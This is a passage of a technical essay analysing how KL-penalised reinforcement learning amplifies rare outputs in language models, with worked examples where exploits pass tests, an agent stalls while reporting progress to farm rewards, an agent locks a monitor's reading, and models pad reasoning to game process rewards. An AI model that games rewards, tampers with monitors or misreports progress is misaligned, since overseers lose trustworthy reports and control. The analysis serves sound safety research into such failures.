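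The path of training also depends on the starting probabilities. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If their starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 steps. If the best action instead starts at 1% and the second best at 5%, training moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to leave it. At first both good actions beat the average reward of 0.15, but each logit's gradient is proportional to its action's probability, so the logit of the second-best action grows over four times as fast. Once that action dominates, the average reward is about 0.9, so the best action has an advantage of only 0.1, and its probability has fallen.

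Suppose the action worth 1.0 is an exploit and the action worth 0.9 is honest work. A run from the second starting point would look honest for thousands of steps and then switch to the exploit, so a developer who tested the model after 1,000 steps would see no sign of the change.

In tasks with many steps, the delay can be far longer. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) cites a result that, for some tasks with many states and a discount factor above 0.96, softmax policy gradient can need exponentially many updates or more to get moderately close to the optimum. This slowdown occurs where the best action's probability is close to zero. The convergence theorem therefore shows where exact, unpenalized training ends up, but it does not give a useful estimate of how long that takes.

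An entropy bonus changes the policy that training converges to. Mei and colleagues prove that, with a bonus of weight τ, this is the plain softmax policy with temperature τ, where no odds multiplier can exceed exp(1/τ). The remaining shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but the rate depends on the lowest probability of any action during training, which can be tiny when τ is small. Mei and colleagues also propose training with the bonus first and then turning it off. The number of steps their proof allows for the first stage grows in proportion to exp(1/τ), the same factor as the cap. This is only an upper limit on the time needed, but it casts doubt on whether a run of a few thousand steps reaches the optimum when τ is small.

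### When early noise gets locked in

The calculations so far assume exact gradients or exact rewards. With noisy rewards, a policy that becomes more deterministic as it trains can settle on the wrong output because of a few unlucky samples. Researchers have studied this in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm.

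*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a learner that chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(ηₜ · m), where m is the arm's average observed reward so far. The inverse temperature in round t, ηₜ, is equivalent to 1/β and rises as the learner gathers data. The paper proves that if ηₜ is above 2 · log t from the start, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds on at least one two-armed problem with rewards between 0 and 1.

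In their example, one arm always pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the better arm pays 1 60% of the time, the learner tries each arm once, and ηₜ = 4 · log t. The better arm has a 40% chance of paying 0 on its first trial. Its average reward is then 0, and the learner chooses it in round t with probability 1/(1 + t²). This probability shrinks so quickly that the learner has a 68% chance of never trying the better arm again, so the overall chance of getting stuck on the worse arm forever is 27%.

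This can't happen at a fixed temperature. With β = 0.1, the learner would still try the unlucky arm about once in 150 rounds, and that arm's average would eventually recover. But at a fixed temperature the learner also keeps choosing the worse arm at a constant rate, so regret again grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

No single rate of increase avoids both problems. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that even a learner who knew the true averages would need ηₜ to grow at least about as fast as (log t)/d, where d is the gap between the two averages, to keep regret close to the best achievable. For a gap of 0.1 that is 10 · log t, five times a rate that can cause lock-in when used from the start. They address this by holding ηₜ at 1 for an initial period and raising it afterwards. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the initial period lasts about 120,000 rounds. Setting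 its length requires knowing the gap in advance, so they also propose a method that adds more randomness to the scores of arms with fewer trials.

Repeated mirror-descent updates raise the inverse temperature faster than any of these schedules, because the inverse temperature grows linearly with the number of updates rather than logarithmically. At 0.1 per update, it passes 2 · log k after about 90 updates. The theorem does not transfer directly, since the bandit learner scores an arm by the average of all its past rewards, while policy-gradient training uses the latest batch. But in both cases, a bad early record for an output can't be corrected once the policy stops producing that output. A flaky test that fails a correct program at the wrong moment could therefore do lasting damage.

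Overman and Bayati find that a rising inverse temperature does little harm when there are many arms whose true averages are spread between 0 and 1, with plenty close to 1. The learner may still commit early, but probably to an arm almost as good as the best. In their schedule, ηₜ grows logarithmically and reaches a final value proportional to the number of arms. With about √T arms and T rounds, regret then grows roughly like √T.

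Their simulations hold the inverse temperature η constant within each run. With 10 arms and 1,000 rounds, η = 1 gave almost random choices, and η = 50, which corresponds to β = 0.02, was nearly indistinguishable from always picking the arm with the best average so far. If 10 averages are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best leads the second best by 0.09 on average. At η = 50, a gap of that size multiplies the odds of choosing the best arm over the second best by 94.

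Overman and Bayati also tested a version with a KL penalty towards a reference policy based on prior estimates of each arm's quality. When the estimates were good, the penalty reduced regret. When they added random errors to the estimates, the penalized version did worst of all at low η, because the penalty kept the policy close to a reference that ranked the arms wrongly. They describe the link between their bandit and GRPO as only a structural analogy. The analogy is also limited for reward hacking, because "close to the best" means close in measured reward. If many high-scoring outputs are exploits, the policy can commit early to one of them without losing measured reward.

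### Whether the code applies the penalty

Code may fail to produce the intended penalty even when its configuration file lists a positive β. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares four implementations of the penalty, each combining one of two estimates of the KL divergence with one of two places to put that estimate.

The first estimate, K1, is the log ratio log[π/π₀] for each sampled token. The second, K3, is ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is π₀/π, the expression in GRPO's penalty. Both have the right average value. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, in which case the algorithm treats it as a fixed number attached to the sample. Or it can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and differentiate it directly. These choices lead to different gradients:

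| Estimate and place | What the average gradient penalizes | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π₀), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | KL(π₀ ‖ π), token by token | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π₀) minus KL(π₀ ‖ π) | Partial or complete collapse |

Only K1 in the reward gives the objective whose optimum has the cap exp(Δ/β). K1 in the loss pushes down the log-probability of every sampled token, but its average gradient is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Training then behaves as if β were zero, with added noise. This setup therefore has no cap, even if the settings list β = 0.1, for which the formula gives a cap of 22,026 when Δ = 1.

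Putting K3 in the reward is worse than using no penalty. If we treat each output in the coding task as a single token, K3 acts as a penalty of KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π₀ ‖ π). At a pass rate of 99%, both terms are 4.5 nats and cancel. At 99.99%, the first is 4.6 nats and the second is 9.1 nats, so the penalty has become a bonus of about 4.5 nats. The bonus grows without limit as failures become rarer. It would also grow if passes became rarer, so the term can drive the policy to either extreme. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapses they observed to the bias and variance of the gradient that K3 produces when it is in the reward.

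They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Subtracting K3 from the reward caused a partial or complete collapse at every value of β. Adding K1 to the loss made Llama's training unstable at every value except 0.1. When training with K1 in the loss was stable, it performed about as well as training without a penalty, as one would expect because the K1 term's gradient averages zero.

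Of the two stable methods, K1 in the reward did better than GRPO's K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative gains over K3 for Qwen were 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, they were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the science questions. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether the correct gradient also limits exploits.

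Adding either estimate to both the reward and the loss also gives the intended gradient if the current policy produced the samples. None of the four combinations in the table is exact when samples come from an older policy, which is common in large runs that generate text and update the model in parallel.

### How small β is in practice

In runs by Shah and colleagues, lower values of the penalty coefficient β gave higher mathematics scores with both stable methods, which illustrates why developers favor small coefficients. Training without a penalty did best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. Shah and colleagues report that the DAPO recipe drops the penalty to let the model explore more and to save memory. Dymetman describes recent work that rejects the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The training library Prime-RL appears to have removed its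 KL loss term.

A weak penalty can still stabilize training. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles using samples from a policy up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it with β = 0.005. They also note earlier work in which regular resets of the reference closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

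The cap is too loose to explain this benefit, as it was in the PPO runs by Fu and colleagues at the same β. These runs lasted at most 350 steps. If each step added 0.1 to the log odds, the total increase would be at most 35, far below the cap of 200. The penalty must have helped by changing the path of training, perhaps by reducing the errors from old samples.

For coefficients this small, run length and update size probably limit amplification more than β does. Real gradient steps follow no simple rule, so developers have to measure how much the log odds between known outputs change.

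### Reading a fall in entropy

Developers often monitor entropy during training to see how deterministic the policy has become. Entropy is the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own outputs, and it is zero if the output is always the same. Shah and colleagues tracked it on a mathematics test set and on biology questions in the Qwen2.5-7B runs. Entropy stayed lower with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, although K1 in the reward gave better scores. They say that the difference in entropy does not explain the gap in performance.

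A fall in entropy is hard to interpret because it can have two causes: failures may become rarer, or the policy may concentrate on fewer of the passing outputs. Suppose the coding task has 90 equally likely honest programs, one exploit, and a million equally likely ways to fail. The entropy is then:

| Policy | Entropy (nats) | Entropy among passing outputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, 1% pass | 13.8 | 4.4 |
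| 99% pass, original proportions kept | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 99% pass, all passes are one program | 0.2 | 0 |

Most of the fall happens even if training doesn't change the relative odds of passing outputs. Measuring entropy among passing outputs distinguishes this case from one in which training does change those odds, but it doesn't show whether the dominant program is a legitimate solution or an exploit.

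## Bounds on the gap when rewards are summed over many steps

An agent that runs commands, reads the results and tries again may earn a reward after each decision. Training then compares returns, the sums of rewards over an episode. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the returns of two 200-step episodes can differ by as much as 200, so keeping each reward between 0 and 1 no longer caps amplification at exp(1/β). The cap still holds if the only reward comes from a single pass/fail check at the end and the agent's actions fully determine what happens next.

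### Soft values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the ordinary value of a state as the expected sum of rewards from that state onward under a given policy. A state is everything that matters for what comes next, which for a language model is the text so far.

Under a KL penalty the future also brings penalties, and the soft value subtracts them. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the expected sum, over future steps t, of

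γᵗ · (reward at step t − β · KL divergence from the reference policy at step t)

where γ is the discount factor. Let V(s) be the highest soft value that any policy can reach from state s. Let Q(s, a) be the same quantity when the agent takes action a first, not counting the penalty for that choice. Then

Q(s, a) = reward for a + γ · (average of V over the possible next states)

V(s) = β · log(average of exp(Q(s, a)/β) over actions drawn from π₀)

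and the best policy is

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

This is the formula for single outputs, with Q(s, a) in place of the reward and exp(V(s)/β) in place of Z. At any state, training therefore multiplies the odds between two actions by exp(ΔQ/β), where ΔQ is the difference between their Q values.

A soft value can be much lower than the trained model's reward. In the coding task at β = 0.1, the trained model passes 99.55% of the time, but the soft value of the prompt is only 0.54 because the penalty subtracts 0.1 × 4.56, or about 0.46.

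### How the range grows with the horizon

Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1. A policy that copies the reference incurs no penalty and never receives a negative reward, so its soft value is at least 0, and so is the best policy's. Penalties can only lower the total, so no soft value can exceed the largest possible return. This is H for an episode of H steps, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) with discounting and no fixed end. Liu proves that Q has the same limits, so ΔQ is at most H in the first case and 1/(1 − γ) in the second.

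| Discount factor γ | Largest ΔQ | Cap for one decision at β = 1 | β needed for a cap of 22,026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 22,026 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 × 10^43 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^434 | 100 |

Undiscounted episodes of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps have caps of exp(10/β), exp(100/β) and exp(1,000/β). An agent reaches the cap if one action leads to a reward of 1 on every step and another leads to a reward of 0 on every step, although real tasks may fall well short of this. In an episode of fixed length, the cap depends only on the steps that remain. With 200 steps, it is exp(200/β) for the first decision and exp(1/β) for the last.

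Liu scales the reward at each step to the range from 0 to 1, while *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes the Q values themselves lie in that range. The second convention caps amplification at exp(1/β) per decision at any horizon, but only because it already limits the total reward.

### The odds of whole episodes

An episode's amplification is the product of the amplifications of its actions. Suppose that there is no discounting and that each action fixes the next state. The logarithm of one action's amplification is then

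(reward + V(next state) − V(current state))/β

When we add these terms over an episode, every intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The value after the last step is zero, which leaves

amplification of the episode = exp((return − V(first state))/β)

The last term is the same for two episodes that start from the same point, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(return gap/β). Returns over H steps lie between 0 and H, so this factor is at most exp(H/β). The cap is the same for a whole episode of H decisions as for its first decision alone.

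Discounting breaks this cancellation because each next value is multiplied by γ. Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 at each step, with no effect on later steps. ΔQ is then 1 at every step for any γ. Over 100 steps, training multiplies the odds of always choosing 1 over always choosing 0 by exp(100/β), even though the discounted returns of these two episodes differ by less than 10 at γ = 0.9.

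The caps in the table therefore apply to single decisions. A long discounted episode can exceed them because Liu's objective discounts later penalties along with later rewards. If developers discount the rewards but not the penalties, the gap in discounted returns again determines the odds of one episode against another.

### One pass/fail reward at the end

Now suppose that the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, without discounting. We can work backwards to show that every soft value lies between 0 and 1:

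1. After the last action, Q is the reward itself, so it lies between 0 and 1.
2. V comes from an average of exp(Q/β) over actions. That average lies between its smallest and largest terms, so V lies between the smallest and largest Q.
3. One step earlier there is no reward, so Q is an average of the next states' V and also lies between 0 and 1.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers every earlier state.

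ΔQ is therefore at most 1, so no decision has an odds multiplier above exp(1/β), however long the episode is. This also holds in random environments, because step 3 allows for averaging over next states.

In text generation, each token is appended to the text to give the next state, so transitions are deterministic and the per-token terms cancel in the same way. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the sum of the log ratios of an answer's tokens as R/β − log Z, where R is the final reward. Treating the whole answer as one action gives the same result, so the odds multiplier between two answers cannot exceed exp(1/β), whatever their length. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives the same change in the odds of passing. Zhang penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the samples, so that result limits a single update and not a whole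 training run.

For deterministic tasks, *Q♯* (2025) shows that the soft value no longer needs a step-by-step recursion. It can come directly from the reference model's completions of the text so far. If the reference model would pass from state s with probability p(s), then

V(s) = β · log(1 + p(s) · (exp(1/β) − 1))

Here is how this works for one passing answer to the coding task at β = 0.1. The model starts with a good plan, introduces a bug and then fixes it:

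| Text so far | Reference model's chance of passing from here | Soft value | Amplification of the latest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1% | 0.54 | |
| Good plan | 10% | 0.77 | 9.96 |
| Plan and a bug | 2% | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Finished, bug fixed | 100% | 1 | 49.9 |

The three factors multiply to 99.6, the amplification of every passing output at this β. Spreading the answer over more tokens splits this amplification into smaller factors. In a 10,000-token answer, the average log ratio per token can be at most 0.001 at β = 0.1. The probability of a whole answer can therefore change a lot even when the ratio for each token is close to 1.

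Discounting the final reward keeps it between 0 and 1, but it also favors short answers. Suppose γ = 0.999 per token and the KL penalty is not discounted. A pass after 100 tokens then gets a reward of 0.905, while a pass after 1,000 tokens gets 0.368. If exploits take 100 tokens and honest passes take 1,000, then at β = 0.1 the odds of an exploit relative to an honest pass rise by a factor of 215. Exploits go from one-ninth as common as honest passes to 24 times as common.

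### Updates based on ordinary values

Algorithms often use ordinary advantages, calculated under the policy that generated the samples, instead of soft values. Zhang studies an update whose target multiplies each token's probability by exp(A/β), where A is the ordinary advantage, then rescales the probabilities of the possible next tokens to sum to 1. The product of these rescaled factors over a whole answer equals exp(R/β)/Z only if the product of the rescaling constants is the same for every answer.

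This can break the tie between honest passes and exploits. Suppose that the first token of the coding answer either commits the model to the exploit, which always passes, or leads to an honest attempt. The reference model chooses the exploit 0.1% of the time, and its honest attempts pass 0.9% of the time. With exact values and β = 0.1, the two calculations give:

| Values used | Exploits | Honest passes | Failures |
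|---|---|---|---|
| Soft values | 9.96% | 89.6% | 0.45% |
| Ordinary values of the reference model | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.02% |

The ordinary value of the honest opening is 0.009, calculated by assuming that the model will keep failing as often as before. The soft value is 0.53, calculated by assuming that training also improves the tokens that follow. With ordinary values, the exploit looks far better than an honest attempt when the model chooses between them, although a finished honest solution earns the same reward.

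In text generation, amplification still can't exceed exp(1/β). The ordinary advantages along an answer add up to its reward minus the average reward, and rescaling can only lower the answer's amplification (by Jensen's inequality). In this example, the exploit becomes 953 times as likely, which is well below the cap of 22,026 but far above the limit of 1/p, or 100, that holds when all passing outputs keep their original proportions. The percentages describe the optimum of a single update.

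### When the environment is random

A web search, a flaky test or a reply from another person can turn out differently after the same action. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive what happens to the sum of log ratios in this case. For a final reward R,

β · (sum of the log ratios of the agent's actions) = R − V(first state) − C

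The extra term C is a sum over the agent's actions. Each action contributes the value of the state that follows it minus the average value of the states that could have followed. C is zero if the agent's actions determine every tool output. Xiong and colleagues note that this is the case in most mathematical problem solving with a code interpreter, because the code determines the result. The agent's actions do not determine the reply of a person or another language model.

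The ratio at each decision is still capped at exp(1/β), but the ratios can now multiply across decisions. Consider an agent that works for up to ten rounds. In each round it works either carefully or carelessly, and the reference policy gives each choice a probability of one half. A reviewer then inspects the work with probability one half. An inspection ends the episode, with a reward of 1 for careful work and 0 for careless work. If there is no inspection, the agent starts another round, unless that was the tenth, in which case the episode ends with a reward of 0.

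In every round, careful work is worth 0.5 more than careless work, because there is a 50% chance of an inspection and the choice does not affect the future without one. At β = 1, each round's odds multiplier is exp(0.5), or 1.65, which is below the cap of 2.7. Suppose no inspection occurs in either of two episodes, one with careful work in all ten rounds and one with careless work in all ten. Training multiplies the odds of the careful episode relative to the careless one by exp(0.5) for each round, or 148 in total, whereas the formula for deterministic tasks would leave these odds unchanged because both episodes earn 0. The careful episode's own probability grows by a factor of 8.9, which also exceeds the cap.

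The expected total KL divergence has a limit that does not grow with the number of steps. Let p′ be the trained policy's pass rate and p the reference policy's. The soft value at the start is p′ minus β times the expected total divergence. It is at least p, because the agent could copy the reference policy and incur no penalty. Rearranging gives

expected total KL ≤ (p′ − p)/β ≤ 1/β

In the inspection example, the pass rate rises from 50% to 62%, so at β = 1 the limit on the divergence is about 0.12 nats. The actual divergence is 0.030 nats per round, and episodes last two rounds on average, so the total is 0.06 nats.

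The KL limit allows larger changes than a cap on the odds. At β = 0.1, it permits a KL divergence of 10 nats, which is enough to raise a behavior from about 1 in 1.9 billion episodes to half of them. In a deterministic task with the same β, a behavior has to start at about 1 in 22,000 or more to reach half. The KL limit does not imply that any particular environment would produce such a large increase.

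Large compounding must also be rare under the trained policy. The average of V never falls, because at each step it rises by β times the divergence at that step. Each surprise adds its variance to the average of V², which cannot exceed 1, so the variances sum to at most 1, however many steps there are. By Chebyshev's inequality, |C| is at least 3 in at most one episode in nine. In the other episodes, the amplification is at most exp(4/β). In the example, ten rounds without an inspection happen once in 1,024 episodes.

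Randomness can also prevent the agent from producing the distribution that reweights whole episodes by exp(return/β). Zhang points out that this distribution can change the odds of tool outcomes that the policy does not control. In Liu's example, one action has a small chance of leading to a reward of 1 on every later step and otherwise gives no reward, while the other action leads to a reward of 1/4 on every later step.

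Liu's example has an effective horizon of 40 steps, β = 2 and a 1 in 22,000 chance of the jackpot. If the agent initially chooses each action equally often, reweighting by exp(return/β) would make it gamble 99% of the time. But this calculation assumes the agent can improve the odds of a gamble paying off, which it can't. The best policy it can follow gambles 0.8% of the time. Applying the whole-episode formula to a random environment can therefore greatly overstate how much training favors a lucky gamble.

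### An agent that collects rewards for 200 turns

Suppose an agent can either finish a task honestly for a total reward of 1, or stall and earn 0.1 on every turn in which it reports progress, for up to 200 turns. Stalling for all 200 turns gives a return of 20. If the agent's actions determine what happens next and there is no discounting, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of stalling over honest finishing by exp(19), or about 178 million. If the reference policy stalls in one episode in a million and otherwise finishes honestly, the trained agent stalls in 99.4% of episodes.

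The penalty can't prevent this, because it is smaller than the extra return from stalling. Always stalling produces a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, so the penalty at β = 1 is 13.8 points, while the extra return is 19 points.

With one pass/fail check at the end and no other reward, the multiplier is at most exp(1), or about 2.7. Even if stalling passed the check and honest work failed, stalling would rise from 1 episode in a million to only about 2.7. If both passed, the odds of stalling relative to honest work would not change.

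Discounting reduces the gap. Suppose that the agent decides on its first turn whether to finish immediately or stall for all 200 turns:

| γ | Value of stalling | Lead over finishing immediately | Odds multiplier at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 178 million |
| 0.999 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 28 million |
| 0.99 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 2,100 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

At γ = 0.9, stalling has no advantage if the honest solution is quick. If the honest solution takes 50 turns, its reward is worth only 0.006 on the first turn, and stalling returns almost a full point more. A discount strong enough to remove the incentive to stall can also remove most of the incentive to finish a long task.

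Clipping each turn's reward at 1 would not help, since no turn's reward exceeds 1. Clipping it at 0.1 would make things worse, because it would cut the reward for finishing in a single turn but leave the reward for stalling unchanged. Clipping the return at 1 would restore the cap of 2.7 and give stalling and honest finishing the same return. Dividing every return by 200 would reduce the multiplier to 1.1, but this is equivalent to multiplying β by 200, so the agent would also learn much less from honest success.

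A small bonus on each turn can widen the range of returns even when the main reward comes from a final check. If an agent earns 0.001 for each valid tool call, 200 calls add 0.2 to its return. At β = 0.1, that multiplies by 7.4 the odds of an episode with 200 valid calls over an equally successful one with none. At β = 0.001, the factor is exp(200). Δ therefore has to include all the bonuses the agent can earn in an episode.

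## How large the gaps in long tasks are in practice

The horizon limits how much two actions can differ in value, but most pairs of actions differ by far less than that limit. An agent can often repair a mistake and carry on as before. It then loses only the reward it would have earned during the repair, however long the episode lasts.

### Mistakes that the agent can repair

Suppose an agent looks after a web service for 200 steps and earns 1 for every step on which the service is up. Only once, it chooses between a careful command and a careless one that takes the service down, and restoring the service takes five steps. Suppose also that the reference policy would make the same repair, so the repair adds no penalty. The careless command then lowers the total reward by 5, whether 20 steps remain or 2,000. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the careful command over the careless one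 by exp(5), or about 148, whereas a bound based only on the 200-step horizon would allow a factor of exp(200).

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. For each ordered pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and the diameter, D, is the largest of these averages. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both D and the number of states are finite, the best expected total rewards from any two states differ by at most D, however many steps remain. If they differed by more, an agent in the worse state could do better by first travelling to the better state and then acting as if it had started there, because the journey takes at most D steps on average and the agent loses at most one point per step.

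The bound scales with the reward range, so it is 10D for rewards between 0 and 10. With a reward range of 1, two actions can also differ by up to 1 in immediate reward, so the largest possible gap between them is D + 1. With a discount factor γ, a D-step repair loses at most (1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 4.9 points for a five-step repair, compared with the horizon limit of 100.

Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, give a tighter result for long-run, undiscounted rewards. They compare states by their bias, which measures how much more total reward the agent can expect in the long run by starting in one state instead of another. The span is the largest difference in bias. They prove that the advantage of one state over another is at most

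(best average reward per step) × (expected number of steps to get from the worse state to the better one)

With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is at most the time needed to reach the best state from the state farthest from it, called the one-way diameter. If the best policy averages only 0.2 points per step, a five-step repair loses at most 1 point. The theorem requires that the agent can reach every state from every other, except states that it eventually leaves for good under any policy.

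Their two-state example shows why the direction of travel matters. The agent receives a reward of 0.9 per step in the first state and 1 in the second. Each attempt to move from the first to the second takes one step and has a 5% chance of success. The agent can never go back, so the diameter is infinite. But reaching the better state takes 20 steps on average, and the agent loses only 0.1 reward on each, so the span is only 2. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation* (2018) draws the same distinction between the number of steps a recovery takes and the reward lost along the way.

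These results leave out the KL penalty, which penalizes the trained agent for repairs that the reference policy would seldom make. Let D now be the average length of the repair and K the KL divergence it requires, in nats. The gap is then at most D + 1 + βK, and the odds multiplier is at most exp((D + 1)/β + K). Suppose the five-step repair needs five specific commands, each of which the reference policy would choose 10% of the time. K is then 11.5, which can raise the multiplier by a factor of up to 100,000. A mistake therefore leaves a small gap only if the reference policy already fixes such mistakes fairly often.

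Neither theorem applies literally to a language model, because its state is the text so far, which never returns to an earlier version. But the argument still holds if the agent can reach a state from which it can expect as much reward as before the mistake. An agent that restores a deleted file has roughly done this, apart from the steps and context space it has used. If the only reward comes from a final check, a mistake that the agent repairs in time does not reduce the reward.

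### Actions that the agent cannot undo

Suppose the careless command instead deletes the web service's only database, and no backup exists. The agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode, so the gap equals the whole remaining return:

| Steps remaining | Cost of a five-step outage | Cost of a permanent outage | Odds multiplier against a permanent outage at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 22,026 |
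| 200 | 5 | 200 | 7 × 10^86 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 2,000 | 4 × 10^868 |

Bartlett and Tewari exclude environments where an agent can enter a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards, because no learning algorithm can guarantee in such environments a small loss compared with the best policy.

Here the huge multiplier is useful because it steers the agent away from disaster, but it can also make an exploit with permanent effects much more likely. Suppose the reward comes from a monitor, and honest work earns 0.9 per step. One command at the start of the episode can lock the monitor's reading at 1 for all 200 steps, which earns 20 points more than honest work. If the reference policy issues that command in one episode in a million, the trained agent at β = 1 issues it in 99.8% of episodes.

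Now suppose the developers reset the monitor every five steps, and the agent can tamper again after each reset. The command gains only half a point each time, so training raises its probability at each opportunity from 1 in a million to about 1.6 in a million. The agent could still gain the full 20 points by tampering 40 times, but it would have to choose this extremely unlikely command every time.

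An irreversible action can also have a very small gap. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that can eat cake for an immediate reward of 1, with a 50% chance of moving permanently to a bad state. The expected future loss from eating the cake is 1 + ε, so abstaining is better by only ε. If ε is 0.01, the gap changes the odds by a factor of just 1.1 at β = 0.1.

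In many tasks, finishing is irreversible because it ends the episode, so the agent gives up every reward a longer episode would have brought. This is why the agent that could stall for 200 turns had so much to gain by not finishing.

### Why finer time steps shrink the gaps

Suppose a steering choice is worth 2 points if the agent holds it for a full second. If the agent makes 100 decisions a second, each one is worth only about 0.02 points, because the next decision can correct it a hundredth of a second later.

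Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that in deterministic environments that change smoothly, holding an action for a short time δt and then following the usual policy changes the total value by at most a constant times δt. The proof assumes that the reward for a step is proportional to its length and that the discount factor per step is γ^δt, so the agent looks equally far ahead in time at any step length. They credit Baird (1994) with an informal version of the argument.

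At a fixed β, shorter steps also weaken the effect of the reward. Suppose the reference policy steers left or right with equal probability at every decision, and steering left is better by 2 points per second. At β = 1 with one decision per second, the trained policy steers left 88% of the time. With 100 decisions per second, it steers left only 50.5% of the time if the rewards add up across decisions. Dividing β by 100 restores the 88%. A value of β that works at one step length may therefore be far too large or too small at another.

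Small gaps also make it harder to identify the better action from estimated values. Bellemare and colleagues studied a simulated bicycle an agent must balance and steer to a goal one kilometer away. The agent acts every hundredth of a second, and a successful episode typically lasts at least 50,000 steps, so each step contributes very little. With values stored on a coarse grid, the standard method's policies at first circled the goal forever.

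Their remedy is to calculate values as if the agent will repeat any action that leaves it in the same state. In the cake example this widens the gap from ε to ε/(1 − γ/2), which is about twice as large when γ is close to 1. With this change, the agent in the bicycle task learned to reach the goal earlier in training. For a softmax policy, doubling the gaps has the same effect as halving β, so the way an algorithm defines its values also affects the odds multiplier.

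Tokens are also very short steps, but the smoothness assumption fails for them. Most tokens hardly affect the outcome, but a single token can turn a harmless shell command into one that deletes a directory.

### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

Small gaps at each decision can add up to a large difference in return over a whole episode, because an agent can make the same choice many times. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course and does not directly reward progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

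The boat could presumably have left the lagoon after any lap, so each decision to stay gained only about one lap's worth of points. The high score came from staying for many laps. Limiting the points per hit would not have removed the incentive to stay, because the agent could still hit the same targets repeatedly.

Google DeepMind (2020) explains the behavior as a problem with reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. These rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns a score to each state and gives the agent the change in that score at each step. Without discounting, the rewards along a route add up to the final score minus the initial one, so any loop totals zero. If the boat had earned points for its change in position along the course, a lap of the lagoon would have earned it nothing.

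### Process rewards for reasoning

Summed rewards have caused similar problems in language models trained with process rewards, where a second model scores each step of a solution. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO and β = 0.1. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each reasoning step earned its score, at most 1.

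In the scoring model's training data, a step counted as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. Even a pointless step could therefore count as correct. The language model learned to pad its solutions with steps such as "Step nothing", and some steps were only a single word or an emoji. One response had a return of 146, so it must have contained at least 142 steps.

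The penalty was too weak to stop this. One nonsense step scored 0.13, which offsets 1.3 nats of penalty at β = 0.1. That equals the penalty for always writing a step that the reference policy would write 27% of the time. After a long run of nonsense steps, even the reference policy would probably write another one at least that often.

Gao and colleagues tried two changes. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so extra steps can never raise the return. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step earns only the reward for the answer. When these rewards are added up, every score except the first cancels. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always chose the likeliest token:

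| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus raw process scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Plus normalized process scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Plus normalized process scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

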